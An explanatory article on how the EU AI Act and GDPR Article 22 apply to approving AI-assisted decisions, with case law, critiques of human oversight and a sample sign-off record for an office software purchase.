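The EU's AI Act regulates the approval of AI output most directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Awareness may not be enough, since physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically still did worse when given faulty advice.

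*Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation was published on 24 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were lacking. The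 European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that one standard for high-risk systems has been published and the rest are still under development.

Annex III is a closed list. It includes recruiting and managing workers, admitting students, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and assessing people's creditworthiness. Buying office software isn't on it, but an employer who had a chatbot rate applicants with the hiring table from the DEX example would be using AI for a listed purpose.

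The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits several of the listed high-risk uses to natural persons, so a tool that assesses only companies falls outside those uses. The draft counts self-employed people as natural persons. An office that has a chatbot rank freelance trainers may therefore be closer to a high-risk use than one comparing software firms.

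Adding a human approver doesn't take a use off the list, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. The provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks if the system doesn't profile people. Sorting school applications by grade level can qualify, but scoring, ranking or recommending applicants doesn't. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents, such as one for criteria and another for weights, if their joint output materially influences the decision.

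General-purpose chatbots make it harder to tell who counts as the provider. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot would count as high-risk if the company offering it presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the company does exclude them and an employer still turns the chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer may take on the provider's duties. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

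### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and its Article 22 has no list of sectors. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions for the article to apply:

1. There is a decision about an individual.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for that person or affects them significantly.

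An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it doubtful that a signature is enough to avoid the second condition. The case began with a loan refused after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for the applicant. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weights secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give the score a determining role in granting credit. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

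The court argued mainly that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The same gap opens when a chatbot chooses the weights and a manager signs off on the top-ranked option, because the manager is answerable for the choice but can't explain it.

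A later CJEU ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), deals with the explanation itself. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula alone would not do. It suggested that it could be enough to explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is essentially a sensitivity analysis for one person.

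Together, the two laws reach some multi-criteria decisions and leave others alone:

| Decision | On the AI Act's high-risk list | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Office software from three companies | No | No |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | If the score in effect decides |
| Eligibility for essential public benefits | Yes | If the score in effect decides |
| Choosing a tenant from private applicants | No | Probably, if the score in effect decides |
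| Choosing a site for a clinic | No | No, since it isn't about an individual |

Ordinary purchasing is mostly outside both, but public buyers have rules of their own. For larger contracts, the EU's 2014 procurement directive normally requires them to publish the weights of their criteria in advance, so they can't adopt a chatbot's new weights once the bids are in. They must also tell a losing bidder, on request, what advantages the winning bid had.

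Article 22 may change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise draft among the member states dropped a proposal to weaken it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations between the EU institutions come next, so the existing article still applies.

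### Whether approval adds any control

Both laws rely on a person who can step in, but critics doubt that this person has much control. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the panel's design had misled them.

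An office manager can end up in the same position if the firm buys a tool that recommends suppliers but hides how it weights the criteria. If the manager clicks "approve" and the purchase goes badly, the manager is on record as the person who approved it.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies can therefore do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the staff who used it. Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly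 complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once a human is looking at it.

The usual reply is that these failures come from bad working conditions and that approval works if the reviewer has time, competence and the power to refuse. European data protection authorities took this view in their guidance on Article 22, and the guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 26 also lists competence and authority but not time, which an employer can easily cut. Opening the sources for nine facts at five minutes each takes 45 minutes, so a manager who receives the file ten minutes before the order is due can't open them all.

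A manager's power to refuse to sign depends on what happens after a refusal. If the office's old software licence runs out tonight, rejecting the analysis means having no software tomorrow, and almost anyone would sign. Extending the old licence by a month gives the manager a real choice. The competence needed to sign also depends on the step being approved. Whoever approves the calculation must be able to follow it, but the people best qualified to approve the weights are those whose preferences count, as long as somebody expresses the weights in euros for them.

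An organisation can also look at how often its reviewers refuse to sign off. If 5% of analyses contain a serious error, the chance that 60 in a row contain none is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who has approved 60 out of 60 either happened to receive no analyses with serious errors or missed some. The organisation could find out which by occasionally planting a known error in a file.

Green's criticism is most convincing for officials who process hundreds of cases a week with a tool that has more information about each case than they do. It is weaker for a single purchase, where the manager has more information about the office than any chatbot and can spend a day on the file. Even then, signing off at the end gives the manager little control unless they also approved the criteria and weights when each was set.

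### What the sign-off record contains

A record made at the time shows whether the approval was real. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart may show who was in charge, but it doesn't show what they checked. For the software purchase, one page is enough:

| Item | The office's entry |
|---|---|
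| Question | Software for 20 employees, chosen from three suppliers |
| Who set the weights | The manager and two colleagues, on 16 November 2026, before they asked the chatbot for its own |
| Weights | Cost 0.5, training 0.3, security 0.2, so a security point is worth 6,000 euros a year |
| Entries verified | All nine facts, by a colleague who didn't use the chatbot. All prices are before tax. The 4.4 training days are B's own figure |
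| Model used | Exact name and version, dates of the chats, web search on, the three written offers attached |
| What the chatbot did | Suggested criteria, filled in the fact table, wrote the spreadsheet formulas |
| What people changed | Added data export as a requirement, dropped licence fees as double counting, replaced an estimated security rating for A with the agency's own figure of 4, rejected the chatbot's weights |
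| Result | B 61, C 50. A is out because the insurer requires a rating of at least 5 |
| Remaining doubts | C would win if B's price rose above 97,200 euros or its training above 7.3 days |
| Reason for the choice | C costs 36,000 euros a year more than B, and its advantages are worth 22,800 to the office |
| Approved by | The manager, who had the authority to refuse and a month's extension of the old licence |
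| Answers for it | The manager to the director, and the firm to everyone else |

The model entry needs the exact version and date, because a company can offer several models under one product name and replace them without notice. If a model later turns out to misread offers, the office can use these details to work out which other files to recheck.

The list of changes is the best evidence that somebody exercised judgment. An empty list doesn't prove negligence, because the draft may have been good, but the director should ask what the reviewer looked at. The list should also include rejected suggestions, such as the chatbot's weights.

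A chatbot can fill in most of the record from the saved files. The person who signs should write the reason for the choice, since a chatbot could justify either supplier. If the manager prefers C despite the ranking, he or she should state what the model left out, for example that two colleagues already know C's software. The office can then correct the training figure for C or add a criterion, and check whether C ranks first.

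The office should finish the record before it places the order, because once the software works well, people can easily remember better reasons than the ones they had. It should keep the record at least until the contract ends. If C asks next spring why security counted for so little, the manager can answer from the record.
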